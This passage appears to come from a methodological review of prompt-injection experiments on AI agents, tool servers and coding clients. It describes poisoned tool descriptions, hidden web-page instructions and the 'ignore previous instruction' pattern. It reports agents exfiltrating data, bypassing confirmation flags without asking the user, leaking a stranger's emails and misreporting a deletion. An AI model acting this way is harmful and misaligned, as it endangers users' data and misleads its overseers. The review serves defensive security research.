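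Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 cells that produced a verdict, or 22.9%. Rates by model ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 (2 of 465) to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro (245 of 493). Newer models were not always more resistant. Anthropic's three newest models in the test were all below 2%, and its two older ones were at 12.5% and 14.5%. But Mistral Large 3 was at 43.7%, twice the rate of Mistral Large 2.

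Claude Opus 4.8 complied in 8 of 530 cells and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description. In the other 299 it did neither, so counting only explicit refusals would have greatly understated its resistance. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 10 cells, and in four of those it identified the text as a prompt injection but still sent the data.

### Two detectors and three grades of evidence

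Shaikh and Montaruli wanted to confirm that tools had really run, which benchmarks that score a model's proposed call cannot do. They used two detectors:

- The call detector searched the arguments of every call that the framework dispatched for the canary address or the planted secret, and also looked for reads of the planted file. It combined the agent's transcript with the malicious server's own log.
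- The network detector searched the log of the canary server, a web server at the attacker's address, for requests that arrived during the run.

An attack counted as successful if either detector found something. If the model proposed a call that the framework never dispatched, the cell counted as resistant.

| Strongest evidence in the cell | Cells | Share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The canary server received the secret | 255 | 2.8% |
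| The canary server received a request without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The framework dispatched a matching call, but nothing reached the canary server | 1,371 | 14.9% |

Confirmed theft is rare here mainly because of how the test worked. Of the 1,371 calls in the last row, 1,067 went to tools on the malicious server that recorded the call and returned a dummy result without contacting the canary server. Another 290 only read a planted file, and 14 used a tool that the scenario had ruled out. The 1,067 calls count as compliance because the agents did what the text asked, but they don't show that data would have left the machine.

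The server's log was needed because several frameworks replace tool names with codes in their transcripts, which would have hidden some calls. Shaikh and Montaruli also reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed verdict, and their judgments agreed with the detectors.

The study had no unpoisoned control. The row for OpenAI's plain interface gives results without a framework, but the tool text there was poisoned too. The missing control matters little for calls that contained the canary address, because the agent had no other reason to use that address. The 290 file reads are weaker evidence, because an agent with file tools might open a planted file while exploring the workspace. If all 290 were incidental, the overall rate would fall from 22.9% to 19.8%.

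Without a control, it is also unclear whether the agents in resistant cells could do the user's task at all. This is a practical concern for two older models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B, which had overall rates of only 3.6% and 4.1%. Each had exactly the same rate in nine of the frameworks. The simplest explanation is that the rate was zero in all nine, perhaps because these models rarely produced a tool call the frameworks could run. An arm in which the user makes the same request would settle this.

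### Errors and the repeat run

Shaikh and Montaruli excluded another 237 cells that ended in errors. Counting them all as resistant gives an overall rate of 22.4%, and counting them all as successful attacks gives 24.9%. The range is much wider for some rows. Claude Fable 5's rate stays at 0.4% under the first rule but reaches 13.5% under the second, because the provider's content filter blocked many of its requests before the model produced anything. The 0.4% is therefore the rate for requests that passed the filter.

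Shaikh and Montaruli then ran the whole matrix again. The overall rate changed by 0.1 points, and no framework's rate changed by more than 1.6. Individual cells were less stable, with 635 of the 9,720 (6.5%) getting a different verdict. Since the overall rate hardly changed, roughly equal numbers of cells must have changed in each direction, so as many as 15% of the successful attacks may have failed the second time. One run per cell is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of cells, but not to support a claim about a particular scenario with a particular model and framework.

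### Similar averages and different models

Nine of the frameworks, including the plain interface, had pooled rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The differences among them were not significant (chi-squared test, p = 0.91), and Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that resistance comes from the model. They also read the code and found support for this, since none of the frameworks checks a tool's description before passing it to the model. They reported the problem to four organizations in five disclosures, and all five were rejected. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is meant to pass on a server's information exactly as supplied.

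A simple filter would not have fully solved the problem. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote one that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. Six of those nine merely included guidance to use another tool on the same server, which is legitimate but resembles an unrequested instruction.

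The p-value of 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks because the test treats cells as independent, although every framework ran the same scenarios with nearly the same models. Shaikh and Montaruli call the statistic descriptive. Opposite effects in different models can also cancel out in an average, as in the invented example above. When Shaikh and Montaruli compared the nine frameworks within each model, the gap between the highest and lowest rates ranged from zero for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 to 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick, with a median of 10.2 points.

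Some of that gap is chance, because the highest of nine rates would usually exceed the lowest even if the framework made no difference, and each rate rests on at most 45 runs. If 6.5% of cells change on a rerun, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points, so the median gap of 10.2 points is poor evidence that a typical model behaves differently in different frameworks. But Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 36.5 points is far too large for chance of that size, so the framework did matter for that model.

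### Three frameworks that stood apart

| Framework | Attack success | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completes the outgoing call that the model proposes |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It refuses to register two tools with the same name |
| smolagents | 34.4% | The model writes program code instead of structured tool calls |

In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server copied the name of a legitimate tool. Pydantic AI stopped with an error in these cases, so 250 cells counted as resistant even though no model had read anything. Without those cells, its rate is 123 of 492, or 25.0%, about the same as for the nine other frameworks. The error does protect the user, but it doesn't show whether a model would have complied.

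In five other frameworks, the same clash would have made the adapters fail or drop one of the tools, so Shaikh and Montaruli wrote code that kept the malicious one. Four of these five are among the nine frameworks with similar rates, so some of that similarity comes from the testers' code. The rates would probably have been lower if the code had kept the legitimate tool or let the adapters fail.

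AG2's rate is low because of how it executes calls. The models still proposed the malicious calls, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn that a different way of executing them would let them run. A benchmark that scored proposed calls would probably have given AG2 a rate close to those of the other frameworks.

For smolagents, they suggest that safety training on structured tool calls doesn't carry over to tools that look like Python code. Another possibility is that some models can write code but struggle with structured calls. If DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 really had no successful attacks in the nine similar frameworks, all 41 successful attacks on them came from the other three, probably mostly from smolagents. Smolagents had about 73 more successful attacks than it would have had at the nine frameworks' average rate, and these two models could account for up to 41 of those. If so, smolagents made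 the two models better able to carry out the instructions rather than more likely to trust them.

### Changing the client of a coding agent

Shaikh and Montaruli gave every model the same system prompt, but finished products come with their own. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, July 2026) tested coding agents in four such products by asking them to set up a software project. The project's documentation directed the agent to a misspelled package, an outdated version with known flaws, or an untrusted registry (a server that distributes packages). The study counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything, because a malicious package can run code during installation.

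The user asked the agent to read the project's files and install everything they listed, so the instructions in the documentation were not quite unrequested. The study tested whether the agent noticed a danger in instructions it had reason to follow. Still, it held the text and the model fixed while changing the client, which few other studies have done. The table shows how often two Claude models caught the untrusted registry in Claude Code and in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line.

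| Registry | Model | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the user's own machine | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| On the user's own machine | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At an outside web address | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| At an outside web address | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With the local registry, moving Opus from Claude Code to Copilot CLI cut detection from 100% to 30% (p = 0.0001). With the outside registry, the same move raised Sonnet's detection from 0% to 100% (p = 0.00001). So neither client is safer in general. The outside registry results also show a large interaction between client and model, since changing the client had no effect on Opus's detection rate. However, that rate was already 100% in Claude Code, so it could not have risen.

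Sonnet's results changed with the client on other attacks too. It caught a poisoned configuration file in all ten runs in Claude Code but in none in Copilot CLI. It caught easily confused package names more often in Copilot CLI (55 of 60) than in Claude Code (37 of 60). Some attacks could not have revealed a client effect because every agent responded the same way in every client. No agent refused an outdated version with known flaws, and every agent always caught a malicious suggestion in an error message.

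Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's success with the local registry to its approval step. The client normally shows a command and waits for approval, which gives the model a chance to stop if something looks suspicious. They credit Copilot CLI's success with the outside registry to security advice in its system prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate either, because changing the client changed the prompt, tools and approval settings together. Every run was also a single non-interactive command, so nobody could approve anything. When Opus refused, it had downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected passwords and keys. A prompt or set of tools that encourages inspection could produce that behaviour without an approval step. Adding Copilot CLI's security advice to Claude Code, and separately changing only the approval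 setting in each client, would test each explanation on its own.

Only Opus and Sonnet ran in more than one client, so only four of the nine configurations can be used to separate the effect of the client from that of the model. In one attack, the documentation gave a legitimate reason to use an extra registry, which also supplied a poisoned version of a common package. Every configuration with Claude Code or Copilot CLI caught this in all ten runs, while those with Codex CLI and Cursor caught it in at most two. Bagmar and Saraf at one point attribute this difference to the client family. But all five configurations that caught the attack every time ran Claude models, and Codex CLI ran only GPT models, so the difference could equally be due to the models. Cursor ran in an automatic mode that chooses a model for each request, so its results can't be attributed to a particular model.

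Bagmar and Saraf also ran benign controls, which were projects with no attack in them. Every agent installed the right packages and gave no false warnings, so the agents that caught attacks weren't just suspicious of every project. But there were only a few controls, and the paper doesn't describe one with a legitimate private registry. Such a control would most closely match the attacks in the table, and would show whether Sonnet in Copilot CLI recognizes a malicious registry or objects to any outside one.

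### Approval settings

Requiring approval can change the outcome even when the model behaves identically. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), the user asked to delete a note, and a test server offered a tool that could delete it. With default settings, OpenCode and four developer frameworks deleted the note without asking. Crush and Codex CLI, two coding agents that ran interactively, showed a dialog first, and cancelling it stopped the call before it reached the server. If a tester had cancelled every dialog, these two clients would have had a deletion rate of zero, no matter how often the model tried to call the tool.

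Some servers build a confirmation step into the tool by requiring the caller to set a flag. In another version of the test, the model could set this flag, and it did so without involving the user. A harmless tool for listing notes then returned text with a request to delete another note. Even when that text didn't mention the flag, 127 of 169 attempts to get past the confirmation step succeeded (75%). A tester who records an action as "confirmed" therefore also has to record whether the user or the model confirmed it.

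The simplest way to measure compliance is to approve every call inside a sandbox and log what the model proposed. To measure how well users are protected, the tester needs a realistic rule for answering approval dialogs, fixed in advance, and should report completed actions separately. Comparing a client that approves calls automatically with one where a person clicked "deny" mixes the two measurements. If the client reports denials to the model, they can also change which calls it proposes later.

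### One model in three personal assistants

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, tested personal assistants that have access to a user's files and email. They built 120 cases in which the planted text arrived in a skill file (a set of working instructions for the agent), an email or a web page. They tried each case three times and counted the majority outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in three clients:

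| Client | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the choice of client alone shifted the success rate by 8.6 points, and that Nanobot reversed the ranking of skill files and email. The numbers are too small to support either claim firmly. OpenClaw's rates fit 40 cases per channel, as expected from 120 cases. The other two clients' rates fit 24 cases per channel, and some are impossible with 40. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the clients may not have faced the same cases.

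If Nanobot's overall rate is 35 of 72 and OpenClaw's is 48 of 120, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −6 to 23 points. The reversal in Nanobot depends on three cases, since email succeeded in 15 of 24 and skill files in 12. NemoClaw's 5.8-point increase is another reason for caution. NemoClaw is a protective layer around OpenClaw that restricts access to files and the network, which seems unlikely to make the agent more compliant. The increase more likely came from chance or a different mix of cases.

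The test also lacks a neutral control. In many cases, the attack counted as successful if the agent put confidential values in a report or an email draft. Users asked for sixteen such documents towards the end of each conversation, and an agent might include those values without being told to. A client that encourages detailed reports would then seem more vulnerable to injection than it is.

OpenClaw was the only client in which Wei and colleagues tested all five models, with rates ranging from 40.0% to 75.0%. The other four models never ran in a second client, so the study can't show whether changing the client would have affected them as it affected Sonnet.

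### Seven products with different models

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested seven products in November 2025 with four poisoned tools. The tools' descriptions contained instructions to read private files, log the user's activity, create a misleading link, or download and run a script. The logging tool is the most similar to the weather server's feedback request. Its description claimed the highest priority and instructed the agent to call it before any tool on any other server. No user had asked for this call, which recorded what the user had typed but did no immediate damage.

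| Product | Model | Response to the tool that asked to run first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial: called it only if the user asked |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial: honoured the claim of priority to some extent |
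| Cursor | Several, with default settings | Unsafe: called it before other tools |

Cursor was also the only product to fail all four tests. Huang and colleagues call it the most vulnerable and blame its lack of checks and warnings. But it was the only product whose model they don't name, so the model may be responsible. The best comparison is among the three products that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of them was rated "unsafe" in any test. Outside Cursor, the only "unsafe" rating went to Cline, for running a script. Cline used two models, and the paper doesn't specify which one ran the script.

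Claude Desktop's "partial" rating doesn't count as compliance here, because the user requested the call. In the script test, Cursor and Cline got "unsafe" ratings for running the script "when explicitly instructed". The instruction may have come from the user, since in the same test the user suggested that Claude Desktop download the script. If so, the result shows that Cursor and Cline will do something dangerous at a user's request, not that they follow a server's instructions.

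Other ratings reflect how the product displays the model's output. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were rated "safe" from the misleading link because, according to Huang and colleagues, a terminal can't show one, though the model might have written it anyway. Continue showed the link but revealed the real address when the user hovered over it, so it got a "partial" rating. Such features matter to users, but they take effect after the model has followed or ignored the instruction.

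Huang and colleagues don't report how many runs they did, and they report no neutral control. If each rating rests on a single run, a "safe" result is compatible with a compliance rate of up to 79% (the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval). Cursor's result needs a control because an agent might sometimes call a logging tool even if its description were plain. It could reasonably think that its user had installed the tool to keep a log.

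### What to record and hold fixed

A comparison of clients is only interpretable if someone else could rebuild each model-client pair. Names are not enough. Eight of the 18 model identifiers that Shaikh and Montaruli used had no date attached, so a later test under the same name may reach a different model. Wei and colleagues give two different version numbers for OpenClaw in the same paper. For every run, the tester should keep:

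- The client's exact version, all its settings, including approval and sandboxing, and any code the tester wrote to connect it to the servers.
- The model that actually answered, with its date, provider and sampling settings. A product that chooses models automatically can't serve as evidence about any one of them.
- The complete request that the client sent to the model. It reveals the hidden prompt, where the server's text went, whether the client shortened it, and the names and order of the tools. If a product conceals its requests, the tester should at least log which text the server delivered.
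- Each call's progress through four stages: the model proposed it, a person or rule approved it, the client dispatched it, and the server received it. For a run that ended in an error, the log should show whether the model had read the planted text by then.

Across clients, the tester should keep the same model, user requests, planted and neutral texts, other tools, workspace files and rule for answering dialogs. If the aim is to compare products as people use them, the tester should leave each client's own prompt and tools unchanged. To find out why two products differ, the tester has to change one part at a time, starting with approval, since most clients have a setting for it.

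Testers should decide in advance how to handle tools that share a name. In a test of compliance, giving every tool a unique name avoids the problem. If the test is about name clashes, runs that stop before the model reads anything should go in a separate column. Every model-client pair should also have a neutral arm and an arm in which the user requests the same action. That second arm would have shown whether AG2 could complete the outgoing calls at all, and whether DeepSeek-R1 could make them.

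## Observations of deployed agents and public tool servers

In a laboratory, the tester supplies the agent and can read its whole prompt. Outside the laboratory, the tester usually controls only a server or web page and sees only the requests that reach it. Apart from actions that agents took for other reasons, the number of actions in the log equals the number of agents that read the instruction times the rate at which they followed it. The tester can't calculate that rate from the number of actions alone, so the first thing to check in any field observation is whether anyone counted the agents that read the instruction.

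### Hidden requests on a personal website

In April 2026, Monperrus put hidden requests on the pages of a personal website and logged the responses for 11 days. According to *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), each page carried one of three texts, chosen at random, in white letters one pixel high. One text imitated the formats that different agent programs use for tool calls, another was in ordinary English, and the third imitated a system reminder. Each was a request for the agent to open a logging address with a code for the version of the text and the agent's own name added to it.

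The log contains 59 requests. Eleven were tests during setup, which leaves 48 from outside. (The rows below add up to 49, because the published counts don't quite agree.)

| What the request contained | Requests | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The code and a real name | 0 | |
| The code without a real name | 11 | An agent followed the text, or a program copied the address |
| A real name without the code | 1 | An agent partly followed the text, or the name came from the page |
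| Neither, from a crawler that followed the link | 5 | A program copied the address |
| Nothing at all | 32 | Scanners and other background traffic |

Requiring both the code and the name helped separate agents from crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages. Many crawlers open every address they find, and because the hidden text contained the code, a crawler could send it without understanding anything. The agent had to supply the name itself. Two requests from a crawler called Bytespider ended in stray punctuation from the surrounding page code, which shows that a program had cut the address out of the page clumsily.

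*Prompt Injection Experiment* treats Bytespider's requests as mechanical but credits GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, with following the instructions in all three texts, because its four requests included the code. That seems too generous, since GPTBot left the name blank or sent the placeholder unchanged, as a program copying the address would. GPTBot also made two requests from one page within 30 seconds, first with a blank name and then with the placeholder. The write-up interprets this as growing effort, but the page carried the text with several call formats, so it may have contained the address more than once.

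The system reminder may have worked best, since it drew six of the 11 partial confirmations. Subtracting the crawlers' requests leaves four from a visitor identified as Firefox, an ordinary browser, which could have been an agent operating the browser or a curious person reading the page's source. Without those four, the three texts have three, two and two confirmations.

The log could therefore look the same even if no agent complied. It doesn't show that agents resisted either, because nobody knows how many read the text. A web server can count page loads, but a crawler may store a page without any language model acting on it, or remove the hidden text before the page reaches a model. A fourth version that displayed the address without asking anyone to open it would have shown how many visitors follow links anyway. Asking for something the agent has to work out, such as the number of headings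 on the page, would have made copying easier to rule out.

The experiment ended when an unknown third party reported the hidden text to the hosting provider as a policy violation.

### Marked submissions and marked reviews

Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring a rate. Developers submit pull requests to add entries to a popular GitHub list of MCP servers, and the list's maintainer has to approve them. Suspecting that agents were writing many of these requests, the maintainer added a note to the contributing guide, telling automated agents to end the title with three robot emojis and promising to fast-track their submissions. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis.

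The maintainer guessed that agents had also written eight of the other 19. If so, 21 of 29 agents complied, or 72%. The rate would be 53% if agents had written all 40 and 100% if they had written only the 21 marked ones. People are unlikely to end a title with three robot emojis by accident, but some may have added them to get a faster review.

This instruction probably does not count as unrequested, because an agent submitting a project should follow the contributing guide, and its user would welcome a faster review. The test shows that agents in ordinary use read such text and act on it, but it provides little evidence about how they treat instructions unrelated to their task.

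The machine learning conference ICML used the same idea to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, asking for two particular phrases in the review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had less than one chance in ten billion of being drawn. The method flagged 795 reviews by reviewers who had agreed to the ban, about 1% of all reviews. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of any false flag at 0.0001. A person also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instruction.

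The organisers wanted to find reviewers who had given the PDF to a model, and they already had an estimate of how often models would comply. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. At a rate of 80%, the 795 flagged reviews would imply that reviewers had pasted about 1,000 reviews from a model without removing the phrases. The count can't be used to estimate the compliance rate in everyday use, because the organisers don't know how many reviewers gave the PDF to a model. Still, it is strong evidence that models followed a hidden instruction hundreds of times in everyday use, even though the people using them had good reason not to want the phrases in their reviews.

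### Feedback requests on ordinary servers

The weather server's feedback tool has real counterparts. Sanity, which makes software for managing website content, has an MCP server with a tool for reporting problems. Johnsen's *How to get product feedback from agents* describes three places where the company asks agents to use it: the tool's description, the server instructions, and the error message after an unexpected failure. A user who wants a page edited doesn't need a bug report, so these instructions count as unrequested here, though a repair might help that user later.

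Reports arrive every day, but Johnsen doesn't give a reporting rate. Sanity probably has the data to calculate one, since more than 20,000 agents have made three million calls to the server. But the request applies only when something goes wrong, and the server can't detect when an agent finds a result confusing. Errors are easier to count, because the company knows which error messages included the request and could work out how often a report followed.

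A controlled comparison would still need the same kind of error without the request for a report. Sanity already omits this request from routine validation errors, but these are a poor control because agents usually correct them on the next attempt and have less to report. Omitting it from a random half of the unexpected errors would provide a fair control. Even then, the difference would measure only the effect of the request in the error message, since the tool's description and the server instructions would still include requests for reports.

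Johnsen does publish a rate for a milder request. Every tool on the server has an optional "intent" field whose description asks why the agent is making the call, and agents fill it in on 88% of calls. Sampling error is small, since with 20,000 equally weighted agents the 95% interval would be about half a percentage point either way, even if each agent either always or never filled in the field. But an agent might fill in a field called "intent" just because it exists, so the request could account for anywhere from almost none of the 88 points to all of them. More calls wouldn't narrow that range, but Johnsen could measure the request's effect by giving a random half of users the same field with a bare description.

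The rate has also risen with the latest models. They may be more likely to follow servers' instructions, or they may just fill in forms more thoroughly.

Medusa, a company that makes software for online shops, uses both devices on its documentation server. *Two things every MCP author should add* (Juhl, 2026) gives no rates. The optional field is for what the user is trying to build, and its description tells the agent to infer this from the conversation without asking the user, and to leave out secrets and personal information. An agent that complies still passes on facts about the user's project, possibly without the user noticing. A tester who used such a field as the harmless request would therefore also be measuring how readily agents disclose what their users are doing.

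Promotional requests are harder for a server's operator to measure. PromptArmor's *Consensus Connector Risk* lists only one read-only search tool for the server of Consensus, a search service for research papers. If a server with this design asked agents to recommend a paid subscription, a compliant agent would do so in its answer to the user. The server never receives that answer, so the recommendation would not appear in any log of tool calls. The tester would have to run agents with and without the promotional text and compare their answers, because an agent that has used a search service may well name it as a source anyway.

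### Requests from people who are not the owner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how deployed agents responded to orders from strangers. They set up personal agents, each with an owner, on isolated virtual machines with email, chat, files and a command line. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.6 executed commands and transferred files for a researcher who didn't own them. An agent called Ash, running Kimi K2.5, gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the contents of nine messages from other people that were more or less private.

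Ash sent the list in exactly the format the stranger had specified, so no neutral control is needed to establish why it did so. One such case proves that the failure can happen, which is what Shapira and colleagues set out to show. They state that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. They report that the agents complied with "most" requests from non-owners, but this isn't a rate, because the researchers improvised their requests and could keep trying after a refusal.

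The case also can't show which part of the conversation persuaded Ash. The researcher had rejected Ash's suggestions, accused it of violating privacy, claimed that time was running out and specified the file to produce. The study has no version of the conversation without the urgency, so the effect of urgency can't be separated from that of the researcher's other statements.

Another agent, Jarvis, refused when the researcher asked directly for a social security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the email itself, Jarvis sent it with the number included. This suggests that Jarvis was responding to how harmful the request looked rather than to who was asking. Having the owner make both requests would test this.

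These requests came from people in chats and emails, not from tool servers. Some owners had put their agents in chat groups with colleagues, where helping somebody else isn't obviously wrong. An agent may have less reason to treat text in a weather forecast as a legitimate request, so these cases don't predict how it would respond to instructions there. They do support checking outcomes independently of the agent's account, because the agent Ash claimed to have deleted a confidential email that its owner later found still in the mailbox.

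### Surveys of servers and web pages

Surveys can estimate how often agents would encounter planted instructions, if the search can recognise them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* collected 67,057 servers from six public registries and searched the tool descriptions from four of them. It found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations of attacks. Five others directed the model to another tool without apparent bad intent. For example, a tool for listing emails included an instruction to use a second tool to remove an email from the inbox, which a user who only wanted to see the list would not have requested.

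The figure of 18 is low partly because the search looked only for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for labels that demand attention. It would have missed Sanity's polite request for feedback, which contains neither. A survey that looks only for aggressive wording may miss the requests that agents are most likely to follow, since several models in Leong's deletion experiment followed a casual request far more often than a forged notice.

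Registries also give an incomplete picture of which servers are running. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) located 640 live servers on the public internet and tested 414 for security flaws. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared by the next round three days later. Some may have been only temporarily offline, but a survey of live servers goes out of date quickly. Padilla's method also can't reach servers that run only on a user's own machine.

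Web pages are easier to survey. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive from October 2025 for 3,963 suspicious phrases. Removing tutorials, news articles and other discussions left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, so the total reflects how often site owners copied a text more than how many people wrote one.

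More than half of the instructions were meant to disrupt the reader, usually by getting it to produce nonsense. Others were meant to protect content or detect bots, and 598 were traps to make an agent reveal itself, for example by contacting an outside address as in Monperrus's experiment. Another 1,040 promoted a product or other content. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models by asking them to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 0.2% of runs with the raw response from the web server. However, 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in errors, mostly because the input was too long, so the 0.2% figure makes the models look safer than they were.

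The plain-text figure may be too low for a different reason. About half of the instructions in the full collection were in HTTP headers, technical information that a web server sends with a page. Converting the page to plain text removes the headers, so a model can't follow instructions in them. If the sample included such instructions, the rate among runs where the model received an instruction would be higher than 3.9%. None of the runs gave the model tools, so they didn't test whether an agent would take an action.

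*AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search of the same archive by Google's security team, which found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and amateur experiments. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't publish the counts, so the increase could be a handful of new pages or thousands.

### Consent and a safer field test

Field tests affect people who haven't agreed to take part. Visitors to Monperrus's website risked little more than making one extra request, yet somebody still complained. Glama's maintainer promised agents a faster review, then used the emojis to prioritize submissions from people. This disadvantaged users who had their agents follow the guide in good faith. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash tried to protect a stranger's secret by wiping its own email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall by hand.

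The conference's test led the organisers to reject 497 papers, each tied to a reviewer who had broken the ban. These reviewers had accepted the ban beforehand, and the existence of the hidden text was public for almost the entire review period. Researchers still disagree about the method. Atito, a researcher quoted in The Transmitter (2026), calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review. Shah, who led the conference's effort, defends them as "viable and feasible" and reports overwhelming support from researchers.

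A server operator can avoid most of these problems by studying volunteers. The operator would tell them that the server's text may sometimes contain a harmless extra request over the next few months, but not when or what it will be. A random half of the volunteers would get the request, and the rest would get a neutral text. Keeping each volunteer on one text for the whole study is safer than switching between sessions, because an agent with a memory might carry the request over into a session with the neutral text.

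The requested tool should accept only a random code and return a fixed reply, so it collects nothing about the user's work. Volunteers should be able to leave at any time, and the operator should explain the request to them afterwards. The hosting provider should know about the study before it starts, so a complaint doesn't end it.

The operator should compare all users assigned to each text, including those whose client never passed the text to the model, because the server doesn't have the information needed to exclude them. It also lacks information about each user's client, model and approval settings, so volunteers would have to report these.

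Asking for consent reduces the number of participants. Suppose a server has 20,000 users, and 18% of them would trigger a feedback call even if the server did not request one. If every user were enrolled and one session counted per user, the operator would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 1.5 percentage points. If only 1% volunteered, the increase would have to be about 17 points for the same chance of detection. That is enough to detect the 29-point effect in the weather example, but an effect below 17 points would need more volunteers. Volunteers may also watch their agents more closely than other users do, and if they block some of the extra calls, the study will underestimate compliance in ordinary use.
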